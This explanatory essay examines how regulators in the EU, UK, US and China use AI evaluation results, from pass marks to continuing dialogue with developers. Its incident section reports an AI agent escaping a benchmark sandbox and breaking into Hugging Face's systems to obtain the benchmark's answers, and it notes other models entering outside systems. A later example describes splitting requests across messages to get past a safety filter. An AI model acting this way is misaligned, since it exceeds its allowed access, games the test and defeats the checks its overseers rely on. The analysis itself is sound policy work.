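# How regulators use AI evaluation results in practice

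## What an evaluation result is and how it reaches a regulator

An AI evaluation is a structured test or study of what an AI system can do, how it behaves, or how well its safeguards hold. An evaluation result is the score, finding or report that it produces. The companies that build AI systems (developers, or "providers" in EU law) evaluate their own products. Government institutes, private firms and academics also run evaluations. Some results reach regulators, which are public bodies with legal power to permit, inspect, order or punish.

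A regulator could use a test report to decide whether a model goes on sale or whether a company pays a fine. Officials could also use it to start a conversation, asking what the number means and having the company explain itself and perhaps change the product. The law can allow both. Under the EU's AI Act, the European Commission can fine the developers of the most advanced models and have a model withdrawn. But it describes technical talks with those developers as a "first tool of choice" for its AI Office, the department that enforces these rules, and keeps the formal powers for cases where talks are not enough.

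### Kinds of evaluation

Specialists disagree about what the word "evaluation" covers. The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research institute, interviewed 16 experts from AI companies, testing firms, universities and civil society for *Under the radar* (2024). Some used the word only for tests of a model and its outputs, while others also included studies of how a deployed system affects its users or society. Regulators have reason to care about both, so the broader meaning suits their work better.

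A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks that testers score the same way for every model so they can compare models. In June 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute released one called RealityTest, which measures whether AI systems disclose what they are when a user asks. It covers five languages, in text and speech.

In red-teaming, people act as attackers and try to make a system do what it should refuse to do. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) describes four experts at the same institute trying to coax a chatbot into helping with a biological weapon. They phrased the request in various ways, and when the chatbot refused, they used an algorithm of their own. A successful attack proves that the system has a weakness, but a failed attack is weaker evidence that it has none, because someone with more time or a better idea might still get through.

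A human study measures people, typically by comparing how well they do a task with and without an AI system. CIR Magazine's *AI safeguards ‘improving’ as systems advance* summarises the AI Security Institute's findings of December 2025, which included both a benchmark result and a human-study result. AI systems outperformed PhD-level researchers on tests of scientific knowledge, and they helped non-experts succeed at laboratory work that would previously have been beyond them. An official worried about misuse learns more from the laboratory finding, because it concerns what a person can do with an AI system.

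An audit of a deployed system examines the organisation responsible for the model as well as the model itself. The Ada Lovelace Institute's interviewees disagreed about whether audits are part of evaluation or evaluation is part of auditing, but there was more agreement that an audit can also cover how a company develops, deploys and governs its system. For example, an auditor of a bank's loan-scoring system might check a year of real decisions to see whether similar applicants got similar answers, then read the records to see which employees could overrule the system and how often they did.

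Every evaluation result applies to one version of one system. The Ada Lovelace Institute warns that small changes to a model, such as further training on a customer's own data, can alter its behaviour unpredictably and override safety features. The product that the public uses also usually has filters that block some requests and answers. Tests with and without these filters can give very different results and both be correct, so a regulator who reads "the model did X" needs to know whether the testers included the filters.

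### Who tests and who decides

The AI Office is a regulator. It can demand information, require changes and apply sanctions, and according to the European Commission it can also evaluate models itself. Britain and the United States have set up testing institutes, which evaluate AI models but cannot license or fine anyone. These are Britain's AI Security Institute and the American Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which is part of NIST, the Commerce Department's standards agency. In early 2024 the British institute, then called the AI Safety Institute, wrote in a line quoted by the Ada Lovelace Institute that its goal was "not to designate any system as 'safe'", a judgment that a licensing authority would normally have to make.

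Testing institutes also depend on companies for access. According to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, a notice of May 2026, the American centre had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased models, and had just signed new agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. The notice gives "voluntary product improvements" as one purpose. Such arrangements can fail quickly. In September 2026, the White House wanted an American review of new OpenAI and Anthropic models before the British institute tested them, Stan (2026) reported in *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*. Kelly (2026) wrote in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* that Anthropic had declined twice within a month to submit a model to the institute. A regulator with a legal right of access depends less on companies'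 cooperation, at least formally.

Private evaluators have neither a regulator's powers nor an institute's public mandate, and it matters who selects and pays them. In *Public vs Private Bodies*, Stein, Gandhi and colleagues (2024) distinguish between a developer's own staff, outsiders whom the developer selects or pays, and independent outsiders. They also divide an audit into three jobs, which are designing the test, collecting the evidence and judging it, and note that different bodies can do each. They looked at nine high-risk industries, mostly in the United States, and found that public bodies in aviation are heavily involved in all three jobs. For radio-frequency devices, private auditors collect and judge the security information, while public bodies judge only the auditors.

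A regulator that has "received the test results" may have the raw evidence, which officials must judge for themselves, or somebody else's verdict, in which case they must decide whether to trust whoever reached it. In mid-2026 the EU was still working out who would be suitable to give such verdicts. In the European Commission's *Call for participants* (2026), the AI Office asked experts what independence and qualifications it should expect of outside evaluators.

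### How a result arrives

Results reach regulators by several routes, and the route affects who chooses the contents. For filings, the law determines when one is due and the developer writes it. The AI Act requires developers of the most advanced models to assess and reduce serious risks, and most of these companies have signed a Code of Practice that explains how. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice*, each signatory must submit a Safety and Security Model Report before releasing a model and update it as risks change. The report covers the company's risk analysis, its safety measures, the model's behaviour and any external evaluations.

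Developers have more discretion over voluntary briefings, since they can decide whether to give one. Before the AI Office's full powers took effect in August 2026, Anthropic chose to offer the EU's cybersecurity agency access to its Mythos model, according to Agence Europe.

When a regulator makes a formal request, it chooses the questions. The AI Office sent its first requests for information under the AI Act in late August 2026, and Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* lists independent external evaluations among the subjects. Each request has to state its legal basis and purpose, set a deadline and warn of fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers. An evaluation that a developer designed for its own engineers may therefore become evidence in a legal file.

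An authority can also run the test itself instead of relying on the developer's write-up, but it still needs the developer to hand over the model. NIST notes that companies frequently give CAISI versions with the safeguards reduced or removed, so that testers can see what the underlying model can do.

Regulators get published reports when everyone else does. The British institute's Frontier AI Trends Report of December 2025 brought together two years of testing, and the UK government's *Frontier AI Trends report factsheet* (2025) says the report will "inform policy decisions". A survey of trends across many models may help regulators decide which companies to look at, but it is a poor basis for an order against one company.

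Sometimes news of an evaluation comes out because the test went wrong, and the incident matters more than the score. In July 2026 OpenAI was running a benchmark of how well its models exploit software flaws. Hardwareluxx's *Hugging-Face-Hack* recounts that an agent (a model that takes actions on a computer by itself) found an unknown flaw in the test environment, reached the internet and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, to find the benchmark's solution. Anthropic then reviewed more than 140,000 of its own evaluation runs and found three cases in which its models had entered other organisations' systems.

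A single case can reach a regulator by more than one route. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported that the EU was looking into both companies over these break-ins. According to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which summarizes Euronews' reporting, the AI Office first reviewed documents the companies had volunteered, judged them insufficient, and then sent requests for information. The sequence from incident to official request took about seven weeks.

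### Three kinds of use

A regulator can receive a result without using it. The usual terms for describing "use" come from Carol Weiss, an American scholar who studied what officials do with social research. In 1977 Weiss wrote, in a line Carrie Conaway quotes, that officials use research "less to arrive at solutions than to orient themselves to problems". The National Research Council's *Using Science as Evidence in Public Policy* (2012) sets out the categories of use that Weiss and later scholars developed.

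Instrumental use means that evidence changes or settles a particular decision. The National Research Council's clearest example is the American census, whose count goes into a formula that allocates seats in Congress. Conceptual use means that evidence changes how officials understand a problem without settling any particular decision. Symbolic use means that officials cite evidence to justify or postpone a decision they have made on other grounds. Sources label this last category differently. Weiss wrote of "tactical" use, which the William T. Grant Foundation's *Studying the Use of Research Evidence in Policy and Practice* (2015) treats as the same thing as symbolic use, while the National Research Council has a separate category for the ritual of collecting information that no one intends to take seriously.

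Weiss also described imposed use, in which a rule requires officials to apply evidence. Filing duties like the EU's come close to this, but they require only that a report be produced and received, and do not determine what anyone does after reading it.

To see how much the three differ, suppose a developer reports in a filing that outside testers tried 200 times to get a new model to help write malicious software and succeeded 12 times.

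- **Instrumental.** The regulator concludes that the safeguard falls short of what the law requires and orders the company to hold the model back until it has fixed the problem. Had one attempt succeeded instead of 12, the regulator would have let the release go ahead.
- **Conceptual.** The regulator issues no order. But one of its officials notices that nine of the 12 successes came in languages other than English. The office had assumed that safeguards work about equally well in every language, and from then on it asks all developers for figures language by language.
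- **Symbolic.** The head of the regulator has already agreed not to stand in the way, because the government wants the company to build a data centre. The press release points out that the safeguards stopped 94% of attacks. Had 40 attempts succeeded, it would have given the figure as 80%.

A rough way to tell the cases apart is to ask whether a different number would have changed the decision, the officials' understanding of the problem, or only the wording of the announcement. This is hard to judge from outside, since an order and a press release can both cite the same 12 attempts. The National Research Council acknowledges that the boundaries blur, that researchers cannot observe officials' thinking, and that officials themselves probably could not draw sharp lines, although surveys have tried to measure the mix of uses. It also sees some value in officials citing evidence only to win an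 argument, because others can then question that evidence, as a reader of that press release could do by asking about the 6% outside its 94% figure.

In 2024, the Ada Lovelace Institute ranked the possible official uses of AI evaluations by how workable each looked at the time. Exploration, which means gathering evidence to set priorities and shape policy, came first. This is conceptual use in Weiss's terms. Investigating a particular model or company came next, and mandatory testing before a model goes on sale, the most instrumental use, came last.

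### Three views of what results are for

On one view, a regulator should be able to use an evaluation result to answer a legal question and make a decision. Testers turn a legal requirement into a measurement with a threshold, and the outcome determines what the regulator does. A chart in *Towards More Standardized AI Evaluation* (2026) shows a similar sequence, from "What could go wrong?" to "Deploy or block".

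Others hold that regulators mainly use results in a continuing exchange with developers. In this view, the regulator asks about a score, the developer's answers lead to changes in the product or the next test, and most of the improvement happens without anyone issuing an order.

More sceptical observers think officials mostly use evaluation results to justify or delay decisions they have already made. In their view, politics, budgets and industrial strategy determine those decisions, and officials take their public reasons from the test report.

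## The view that results should answer a legal question

People who hold this view want officials to settle the legal question before anyone designs a test, and to commit in advance to what they will do with each possible result.

### From question to decision

Take again the model that outside testers tried 200 times to turn to writing malicious software, with 12 successes. On this view, the regulator would get from the law to a decision as follows:

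1. The law requires "adequate" safeguards against criminal use, so the legal question is whether this model has them.
2. The regulator turns the question into a claim that someone can measure: skilled testers rarely get working malicious software out of the model.
3. Testers check the claim under fixed conditions, such as 200 attempts of two days each with the product's filters switched on.
4. A pass mark, which the regulator has fixed in advance, determines how many successes are too many. Say it allows four.
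5. The regulator decides. Twelve is more than four, so the company may not release the model.
6. The company can appeal. It might argue that the testers left the filters off, or that a limit of four has no basis in the word "adequate".

Officials exercise most of their judgment in setting the claim and the pass mark, before they see any result. Some laws set no pass mark. New York City, for example, requires employers to commission a bias audit of their hiring software and publish a summary, whatever the audit finds.

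*Certified Safe* (2024) applies the whole sequence to the most capable AI models. It proposes approval regulation, under which a company may not sell a product, or in some cases even develop it, until a regulator has approved it on the basis of experiments. American authorities already regulate new aircraft types and new drugs this way. Under the proposal, a company needs permission before it trains a model with more than a set amount of computation. During training, the regulator lists the requirements the model must meet before release, and the company plans an experiment for each one. The experiments take place after training. If the results satisfy every requirement, the regulator issues a document that sets out how the company may deploy the model and which safety measures it must maintain. The regulator and the company would talk a good deal, but mostly about the list and the experiments,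 before either has the final results.

The proposal draws on a case in which a company chose what to test for. In 1937 the laboratory of an American drug maker, S.E. Massengill, cleared a liquid form of a common medicine after testing its flavor, appearance and fragrance. The law did not require the company to test whether it was poisonous. The medicine contained a chemical used in antifreeze, and more than 100 people died. Massengill's tests of flavor may have been good, and better ones would not have prevented the deaths. A 1938 law then required companies to submit evidence of safety before selling a new drug.

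Supporters of pass marks also have more practical reasons. A company that knows the test and the mark can run the test itself before it applies, and can plan its release around the result. Two companies with the same score get the same decision, even if one is large and on good terms with the ministry. A judge can check whether a test measured what the statute requires and whether the testers followed their own procedure, but would struggle to review an official's general impression of a developer. And an agency with few technical staff can pay once for a good test and use it on hundreds of products. This last reason matters less in *Certified Safe*, which expects only a small number of very expensive models to need approval.

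The main obstacles described in the proposal include writing a list of requirements that is both specific and complete, and devising reliable experiments for each one. A company might also use an unapproved model internally, where a check at the point of sale would not catch it.

### What American law already requires

*The Law of Evaluation* (Ho, Martin and Tagal, 2026) argues that American public law already gives federal agencies the mandate and authority to evaluate the AI systems they buy and use. The paper covers government as a user of AI more than as a regulator of developers, although its argument is meant to inform private companies too. One of the laws it relies on, the Government Performance and Results Act of 1993, requires agencies to set goals, compare their results with them and explain any shortfall. More recently, the White House budget office has instructed agencies to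 test "high-impact" AI before deployment, under conditions that resemble real use.

A legal duty to test can change which contract terms a buyer will accept. Ho and colleagues describe a prominent law school that nearly licensed an AI product under terms that forbade any "test or review" of it. A federal agency buying a system that affects people's rights could not have agreed to those terms without conflicting with its procurement rules. But those rules rest on executive policy, so each new administration can rewrite them.

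Ho and colleagues are not arguing for benchmark scores, though. Even if a model does very well on a medical diagnosis benchmark, officials still do not know whether hospitals that use it misdiagnose fewer patients. To find out, they need a comparison with care that does not involve the model. So if the legal question is whether a system improves a public service, the right test is probably a trial with a control group, followed by monitoring after deployment. This is slower and more expensive than a question bank, and it loses some of the convenience that makes pass marks attractive.

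Their examples also show why the choice of measure matters. The US Social Security Administration set a target of processing initial disability claims in 215 days, and its plan relies on automation to reduce the backlog. The plan gives little detail on how the agency will measure the accuracy of its automated tools. A tool that processed claims quickly would help the agency meet its target even if it wrongly rejected them.

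NIST ran a pilot in which several groups of people rated the risks of the same AI applications. For one application, field testers gave an average rating of 5.00 out of 10, while expert annotators gave 3.58. For another, the annotators gave a higher rating than the red-teamers, 3.52 compared with 2.24. If a regulator had failed every application rated above 4, the first would have failed under the field testers' ratings but passed under the annotators'.

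### China's pass marks

In July 2023 China issued regulations requiring the output of chatbots to represent "core socialist values". This rule is open-textured, meaning that it is worded generally and somebody has to interpret it case by case. China's national cybersecurity standards committee, TC260, made it measurable. TC260's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2024) divides unsafe content into 31 risks, including incitement to subvert state power, gender discrimination and the disclosure of trade secrets. Each company has to build three banks of questions and test its model on a random sample from each.

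| Question bank | Minimum size | Minimum sample | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions covering all 31 risks | 2,000 | 1,000 | At least 90% of answers contain none of the risks |
| Questions the model should refuse | 500 | 300 | The model refuses at least 95% |
| Questions the model should answer | 500 | 300 | The model refuses at most 5% |

The company has to reach the 90% mark three times, once with people reading the answers, once with a keyword search and once with a classification model. That still allows 100 unacceptable answers in 1,000. Of the two refusal tests, one uses questions the chatbot should refuse and the other uses questions it should answer, including some about China's political system and history. A chatbot that declined everything would score perfectly on the first test and fail the second, so in principle a company cannot comply by making its chatbot refuse all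 questions about politics. However, Euronews (2024) reported that popular Chinese chatbots declined to discuss the Tiananmen Square protests of 1989.

A national standard with the same figures, the Standardization Administration of China's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025), took effect in November 2025, but only the 90% mark appears in its main text. The bank sizes and refusal rates are in an appendix "for reference", and the whole standard is officially classified as "recommended".

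Companies do the first round of testing themselves or hire someone to do it, then submit the report when they file their service with the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator. Under the 2024 document, a score below the mark does not automatically end the application. The company can explain the failure by offering proof that some other measure makes the service equally safe, or by describing how it plans to meet the requirement later.

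In practice, officials have had more discretion than one would expect from the numbers. *SB 1047 with Socialist Characteristics*, by the pseudonymous Bit Wise, draws on interviews from April to June 2024 with Chinese lawyers who had guided companies through filing. Besides sending in documents, companies gave the authorities accounts so that officials, or possibly outside agencies working for them, could question the model before launch. If the answers were unsatisfactory, the company retrained the model and tried again, sometimes several times. The authorities did not disclose what they tested. One lawyer said a company could not really "fail", because it could always adjust its model and come back. Contact between officials and companies apparently continued after launch.

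Language Log's *Government dampers on AI in the PRC, part 2* quotes a similar account that an employee of an AI company in Hangzhou gave the Financial Times. Officials came to the company's office and audited it in the conference room. The company failed, did not know exactly why, and asked its peers. It passed on the second attempt after months of "guessing and adjusting", according to NBC Chicago, which drew on the same interview.

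This evidence is thin and predates the national standard. Bit Wise also found that sources contradicted each other, and scholars disagree about whether the procedure amounts to a licence or just a registration. But if the accounts are right, the pass marks determined what a company had to submit, and officials used their own undisclosed tests to decide when it could launch. Companies also seem to have had little chance to appeal, because a company that can always try again may never receive a final refusal to challenge.

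The system has nevertheless handled a lot of cases. The regulator had accepted 190 models by August 2024, and 346 services had been filed by the end of March 2025, according to China Daily's *346 generative AI services filed with Cyberspace Administration of China* (2025). AppInChina's *What is China's AIGC Filing?* puts the count at 988 services by June 30, 2026. A common self-assessment presumably helps, since companies do much of the work. Even so, one lawyer told Bit Wise in 2024 that the regulator was struggling to keep up and was considering reserving the thorough procedure for high-risk models.

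### The Workado case

In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, judged an AI product against the accuracy its maker had advertised. Workado, an Arizona company, sold a tool meant to detect AI-written text and advertised it as 98.3% accurate. The legal question concerned only that claim. The FTC's *Analysis of Proposed Consent Order To Aid Public Comment* (2025) explains that the agency alleged the claim was false or misleading, or that Workado lacked the evidence for it when it made the claim.

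According to the FTC's *Complaint*, Workado had not built the model behind its detector or tested it on the kind of text its customers submitted. Students in Norway had developed the model for an undergraduate thesis. They trained it to distinguish research abstracts written by people from those written by ChatGPT, and published their test results online. Workado took its 98.3% accuracy figure from the results on academic text, but marketed the tool mainly for advertising copy and other ordinary prose. On non-academic text, the best accuracy in the students' tests was 74.5%.

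In April 2025 the FTC announced that testing had shown an accuracy of just 53% on general-purpose content, and the head of its consumer protection bureau compared the product to a coin toss. But the 53% (53.2% in the complaint) is the share of AI-written texts that the model caught, while the 98.3% is accuracy, the share of all texts, human and AI-written, that it classified correctly. If the 53.2% and the 74.5% accuracy came from the same test, with equal numbers of human and AI-written texts, the model must have classified about 96% of the human texts correctly, compared with about half for a coin toss.

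The difference between 74.5% and 53% hardly matters for the legal question, because 74.5% contradicts Workado's claim of 98% almost as well as 53% does. The students' results were public, so the FTC did not need a test of its own.

Workado settled without admitting or denying the allegations, so no court examined the figures. The FTC's *Decision and Order*, which became final in August 2025, prohibits the company from making claims about how well its detectors work unless it has competent and reliable evidence. Each violation could cost it up to $53,088. The order sets no minimum accuracy, so Workado may keep selling a detector that misses nearly half of AI-written text, provided it does not mislead customers about its accuracy. Two advocacy groups wanted the FTC to require independent testing, but the commissioners thought the order was sufficient without it.

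In both countries, somebody had already done the hardest part of turning a legal question into a number. Workado chose both the measure and the score to meet when it wrote its advertisement. The Chinese authorities had a list of forbidden content that a reader can compare with a chatbot's answers, and they had decided to accept a failure rate of 10%. This is much harder for a law that requires a developer to keep the risk of a catastrophe "acceptable". Officials would first have to decide how much risk that is, and they would learn little about a rare disaster from a thousand harmless answers. Whether present tests are valid enough to support conclusions of that kind is a separate dispute.

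### Training to the test

The standard objection to pass marks is that companies will learn to pass without making their products any safer. Stu Woo reported in the Wall Street Journal that specialized agencies in China already help companies get their chatbots through the official test, and TelecomLive's summary of the report likens them to test-prep services. Ho and colleagues describe the same problem in benchmarking, where a model trained on the test questions scores well but performs poorly in use. Similarly, when Congress tried to link federal agencies' budgets to their performance, the agencies learned to set goals they could reliably meet.

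Regulators sometimes want companies to train to the test. China's national standard suggests that companies use a bank of risky questions to improve the model and then retest it. The rule works if the chatbot learns from these questions to refuse forbidden requests from the public, and fails if users can still get answers by rewording the questions.

A company can also pass by luck if it repeats the test. Suppose a chatbot refuses 94% of the questions it should refuse, just short of the 95% that China requires. On 300 questions drawn at random from a very large bank, it would still reach 95% about 28% of the time. A company that drew four fresh samples would have roughly a 73% chance of passing at least once without changing the model. TC260's 2024 document set no limit on the number of draws, so a regulator that sees only the final report cannot tell whether the model meets the requirement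 or passed by luck.

Defenders of pass marks reply that regulators can keep the questions secret and replace them often. In China, companies are supposed to update their question banks at least monthly, and officials do not reveal their own questions. The FTC dealt with the problem by requiring Workado to keep documents about any steps it takes to avoid overlap between training data and test data, and about why the test data suits the product's expected use.

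However, keeping the questions secret and changing them regularly removes some of the pass mark's appeal. The company in Hangzhou could not predict the result or find out what it had done wrong. If the questions change every month, companies that apply in March and June take different tests, and someone has to make sure the tests are equally hard. A regulator could reduce these problems by publishing the topics, the pass mark and some sample questions while keeping the live questions secret. It could then show a company the questions it had failed and retire them, so that the company would know what to fix and a court would have something to review.

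## The view that results are material for a continuing exchange

Some people think evaluation results are most useful in discussions between regulators and companies. For example, a regulator can show a company which questions its chatbot failed, and the two can then discuss those failures.

Supporters of this view point out that when a statute demands "appropriate" safeguards, officials and companies still have to work out what is appropriate for a particular product. The developer knows how it built the system, which fixes it tried and what its customers complain about, while the regulator has only a report. By the time officials have read about one version, the developer may also have replaced it. The reason the old version failed then matters more than the verdict on it, because the new one may have the same weakness.

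### A safeguard that fails in 4% of attempts

Suppose a developer has a filter that should stop its chatbot from helping people break into computer networks. Outside testers try 20 techniques for getting past it, 50 times each, and 40 of the 1,000 attempts succeed. The regulator receives a report with a failure rate of 4%. If the pass mark were a failure rate below 5%, the model would pass and nobody would need to ask any questions about the result.

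An official asks which techniques produced the 40 successes. The developer answers that 36 came from one technique, in which the attacker splits a request into harmless-looking pieces and sends them in separate messages. That technique worked in 72% of attempts, and the other 19 together worked in about 0.4%. The 4% failure rate depends on how the testers divided their attempts among the techniques. If they had used split requests in half their attempts, the filter would have failed about 36% of the time. If attempts are independent, an attacker who knows the technique and tries it twice has roughly a 92% chance of getting through.

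The official then asks why splitting works so well and learns that the filter checks each message separately. The company's engineers noticed this months ago and proposed a second filter, but managers postponed it because it would slow the chatbot down. The official now knows the cause of the failure and something about how the company makes decisions.

For the next test, the testers drop most of the techniques that rarely worked. They make 500 attempts with split requests, including a new variant that spreads the pieces over two accounts. They also run ordinary conversations, because a filter that reads everything may block legitimate questions from network administrators. Suppose the developer has added the second filter, and split requests from one account now succeed only 6% of the time. Those spread over two accounts still succeed 40% of the time, so the official next asks how the company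 detects linked accounts.

A defender of pass marks could reply that the regulator should have set a mark for each technique rather than for the average. That would have caught the original weakness, which was already on the testers' list. But nobody had listed the two-account variant until the developer explained how its filter worked.

### How general rules get their meaning

In *Regulatory Conversations*, the legal scholar Julia Black (2002) uses discourse analysis, the study of how people use language, to examine how regulators, companies and others involved in regulation talk to each other. The meaning of words varies with context, and people who deal with each other regularly develop shared ways of using them. In the example, officials and developers might come to agree over a year of meetings that "appropriate" safeguards include a filter that checks whole conversations, although the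 statute does not mention one.

Black also stresses that language is closely tied to power and that people can contest what words mean. The choice of unit is a small example. A developer would presumably prefer to discuss failures per attempt, which gives 4%, while an official worried about skilled attackers should prefer the success rate of the best technique, which gives 72%. If people come to talk in terms of failures per attempt, the developer will have gotten its preferred measure, possibly without open debate.

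*Forms and Paradoxes of Principles Based Regulation* (Black, 2008) examined Britain's Financial Services Authority, which wanted to rely more on broad principles and less on detailed rules. Black concluded that this could work if regulators and firms engaged closely and trusted each other, and if firms wanted to do more than the minimum. But a regime meant to build trust needs a good deal of it from the start. Firms that are unsure what regulators will accept may also become more cautious instead of using their freedom to find better solutions.

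Detailed rules would not necessarily avoid these problems, because companies can exploit gaps in them. Black recommends combining rules with principles. At the time, the Authority's handbook was still several thousand pages long.

Letting conversation settle what a rule means also faces a philosophical objection. *Regulatory Interpretation* (2010) contrasts the conversational account with a "constructive" one based on the legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin, who thought interpreters should look for the reading that best fits and justifies the law. On this view, an official and a developer can agree completely about what "appropriate" means and both be wrong.

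### What can go down the drain

In *Governing the gap*, Huising and Silbey (2011) describe such conversations from day to day. Their team observed an American research university with more than 500 laboratories for six years. In 1999 the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) had recorded over 3,000 violations there, nearly all minor, and the university had agreed to set up a new safety system. It hired coordinators to inspect the laboratories and get scientists to fix problems.

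The coordinators soon found that the written rules gave them little guidance. The city required corridors to be "free of obstruction", but its inspectors could tolerate some equipment if people could still get out. One coordinator asked a safety specialist how much clearance a corridor needed. The specialist could not give a number because it depended on the building and what people did there.

The question of which liquids scientists could pour down laboratory sinks took more work. Scientists disagreed, and some believed that a system in the basement would purify their waste. The coordinators studied the plumbing and asked scientists, specialists, facilities staff and a spouse. One building had once had its own treatment facility, and others had tanks from the 1960s, but later renovations had disconnected some of them. When scientists moved to another building, they kept their habits, so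 a practice that was safe in one building spread to others where it was unsafe.

The coordinators then got the university to put a sticker above laboratory sinks listing 11 categories of substances that could go down the drain. Scientists had to bottle everything else for collection. The specialists objected that no single list could suit every laboratory and that this one would create unnecessary waste. The coordinators accepted some waste in return for a rule people could follow.

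Huising and Silbey call this way of working relational regulation. It depends on understanding how people and their work affect one another, and the goal is to keep practice close to the rules without expecting a perfect match. Their study shows how asking questions can uncover a problem that no single person fully understands. It also shows that a long exchange can end in a fixed rule, which is the kind of result supporters of pass marks favor.

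The coordinators were university employees, though, and their closest equivalents in AI are a developer's compliance staff. Huising and Silbey identify conditions that made the coordinators' work possible, including plenty of unscheduled time, managers who left them alone and a credible threat of outside review. The EPA was due to return, and it lifted its order only after an inspection in the seventh year.

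### Persuasion with sanctions in reserve

In *Responsive Regulation*, a book from the early 1990s, Ayres and Braithwaite explain how that outside threat can support cooperation. They want regulators to try persuasion first, get tougher if a company refuses to cooperate, and return to persuasion when it starts cooperating.

Part of their argument comes from game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others do. They use an example from the political scientist John Scholz, in which a factory must reduce sulfur pollution. The figures are the factory's annual cost and the sulfur removed.

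| | Regulator is flexible | Regulator enforces every rule |
|---|---|---|
| Factory works toward the goal | $2 million, 100 tons | $4 million, 125 tons |
| Factory evades | $1 million, 50 tons | $3 million, 75 tons |

If the factory and the regulator meet only once, the factory saves $1 million by evading and the regulator removes 25 more tons by being strict, whatever the other does. So the factory evades and the regulator is strict, which costs the factory $3 million and removes 75 tons, although both would prefer a cost of $2 million and 100 tons removed.

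Evasion is less profitable when a factory deals with the same regulator repeatedly. Suppose the regulator starts out flexible and then copies what the factory did the year before. A factory that evades saves $1 million in the first year. If it keeps evading, it pays an extra $1 million in the second year, which cancels the saving, and another $1 million every year after that. Evasion pays only if the factory cares little about the future or does not expect to see the regulator again. Similarly, a developer that plans to release several more models has a reason to cooperate.

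Ayres and Braithwaite draw the regulator's options as a pyramid, with persuasion at the wide base, where most cases should end. Above it, in ascending order, are a warning letter, civil penalties, criminal prosecution, temporary suspension of a licence and permanent loss of the licence. They think persuasion works better when a company can see the more severe options above it. But a regulator that has only the most severe option is in a weak position. If officials can punish a television station only by taking it off the air, they will hardly ever do it, and the station knows they are unlikely to act.

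A friendly approach also gives regulators information. In his fieldwork, Braithwaite saw safety managers in coal mines and nursing homes take inspectors aside and point out problems that head office had refused to pay to fix, hoping the inspector would insist on it. The engineers in the filter example might likewise welcome the official's question, since it would strengthen their case against the managers who postponed the fix.

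### Judging the people who build the machine

Sometimes the regulator cannot judge the developer's answer either. *Watching the Watchmaker* (Downer, 2009) describes how the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) deals with this when it certifies new aircraft designs.

Even a simple-looking test involves a lot of judgment. To find out whether an engine can survive a collision with birds, testers run it at high speed and fire birds into it from a cannon. The FAA chose to fire the birds at 200 knots. Critics wanted 250, because aircraft may fly that fast at low altitude, but the FAA replied that a faster bird would put less stress on the most vulnerable part of the fan blade. The pilots' association doubted this. To settle the dispute, officials would need detailed knowledge of that engine, and the bird test is only one of many.

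The FAA therefore authorizes experienced engineers employed by the manufacturers to check designs and oversee tests on its behalf. In 1993 Congress's audit office concluded that the agency was delegating 90% to 95% of its regulatory activities to these engineers. Stein, Gandhi and colleagues count public bodies in aviation as heavily involved in testing, but according to Downer, the industry's own staff do much of the work carried out under the FAA's authority.

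Downer argues that the FAA in effect assesses the people who build aircraft rather than the aircraft themselves, and calls this "second-order" regulation. Over years of contact, its officials learn which engineers are careful, who has doubts about a design and whom colleagues trust. In the filter example, such an official would be particularly interested in the postponed fix, and would ask who decided to postpone it, whether the company's safety engineers can delay a release, and whether the company has volunteered bad results before. The answers would still be useful after the developer had replaced the model.

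Aviation has advantages that AI may lack. Crashes are highly visible, and manufacturers lose business because of them, as the maker of the DC-10 did after a series of accidents. Large fleets of nearly identical aircraft also build up a safety record that officials can compare with their earlier judgments. But if criminals use a chatbot to break into a hospital's network, the hospital may not be the developer's customer, and investigators may never learn which model the criminals used.

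Downer sees flaws in the aviation system. An engineer who helped design a system is unlikely to be its most impartial judge, and manufacturers face commercial pressure. The public also tends to believe the FAA tests the machines itself, so people cannot properly debate how far the agency should trust the manufacturers.

### Does talk lead to better decisions?

These arguments give regulators good reasons to talk to developers, but they do not show that officials make better decisions afterwards. An official who needs a developer's help to interpret a score can also be misled by the developer's explanation. For example, the developer of the filter might have truthfully reassured officials that 19 of the 20 techniques almost never worked.

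The studies do not settle the matter either. Braithwaite and a colleague compared 96 Australian regulators and found a group that had enormous powers and hardly ever used them. This fits the pyramid idea, but Ayres and Braithwaite acknowledge that the data could not show which agencies best achieved their goals. Braithwaite's later online summary of responsive regulation lists several publications as evidence that the approach works, including a review of research on deterring corporate crime.

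Huising and Silbey followed only one university, whose leaders wanted to comply, and had no comparison group. *Rank Has Its Privileges* (Basbug, Cavicchi and Silbey, 2023) notes that there is little empirical evidence on whether laboratory inspection systems of this kind work. *Co-opting regulation*, based on 17 months in a bioscience laboratory, found that professionals used their discretion to combine safety rules with their expert practices. Flexibility may therefore give scientists, or AI engineers, more control over what a rule requires of them.

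A more direct test would give two groups of officials the same evaluation reports and let only one group question the developers. Researchers could then check which group better predicted the failures that appeared after release.

In the filter example, the official learned why the filter failed and how to test it better, but the exchange didn't settle whether a 6% success rate for attackers was low enough. Someone still has to make that decision, which is missing from the view. If the product is on sale during the talks, a developer can also gain by prolonging them.

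### Unequal talks and written records

Metcalf, Moss and colleagues (2022), in *A relationship and not a thing*, agree that accountability depends on relationships, but they think that if only a regulator and a developer are involved, the regulator's standards will drift toward the developer's. Developers also write most of the documentation and can choose what to include. They have a reason not to look for harm, because a company may be liable for dangers it knew about.

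Companies can be the weaker side too. Critics of broad principles complain that regulators can decide afterwards what a principle required. The Hangzhou company was in a similar position, because it did not know exactly why it had failed its audit. And if the regulator reaches its decision through unrecorded conversations, a court has little to review.

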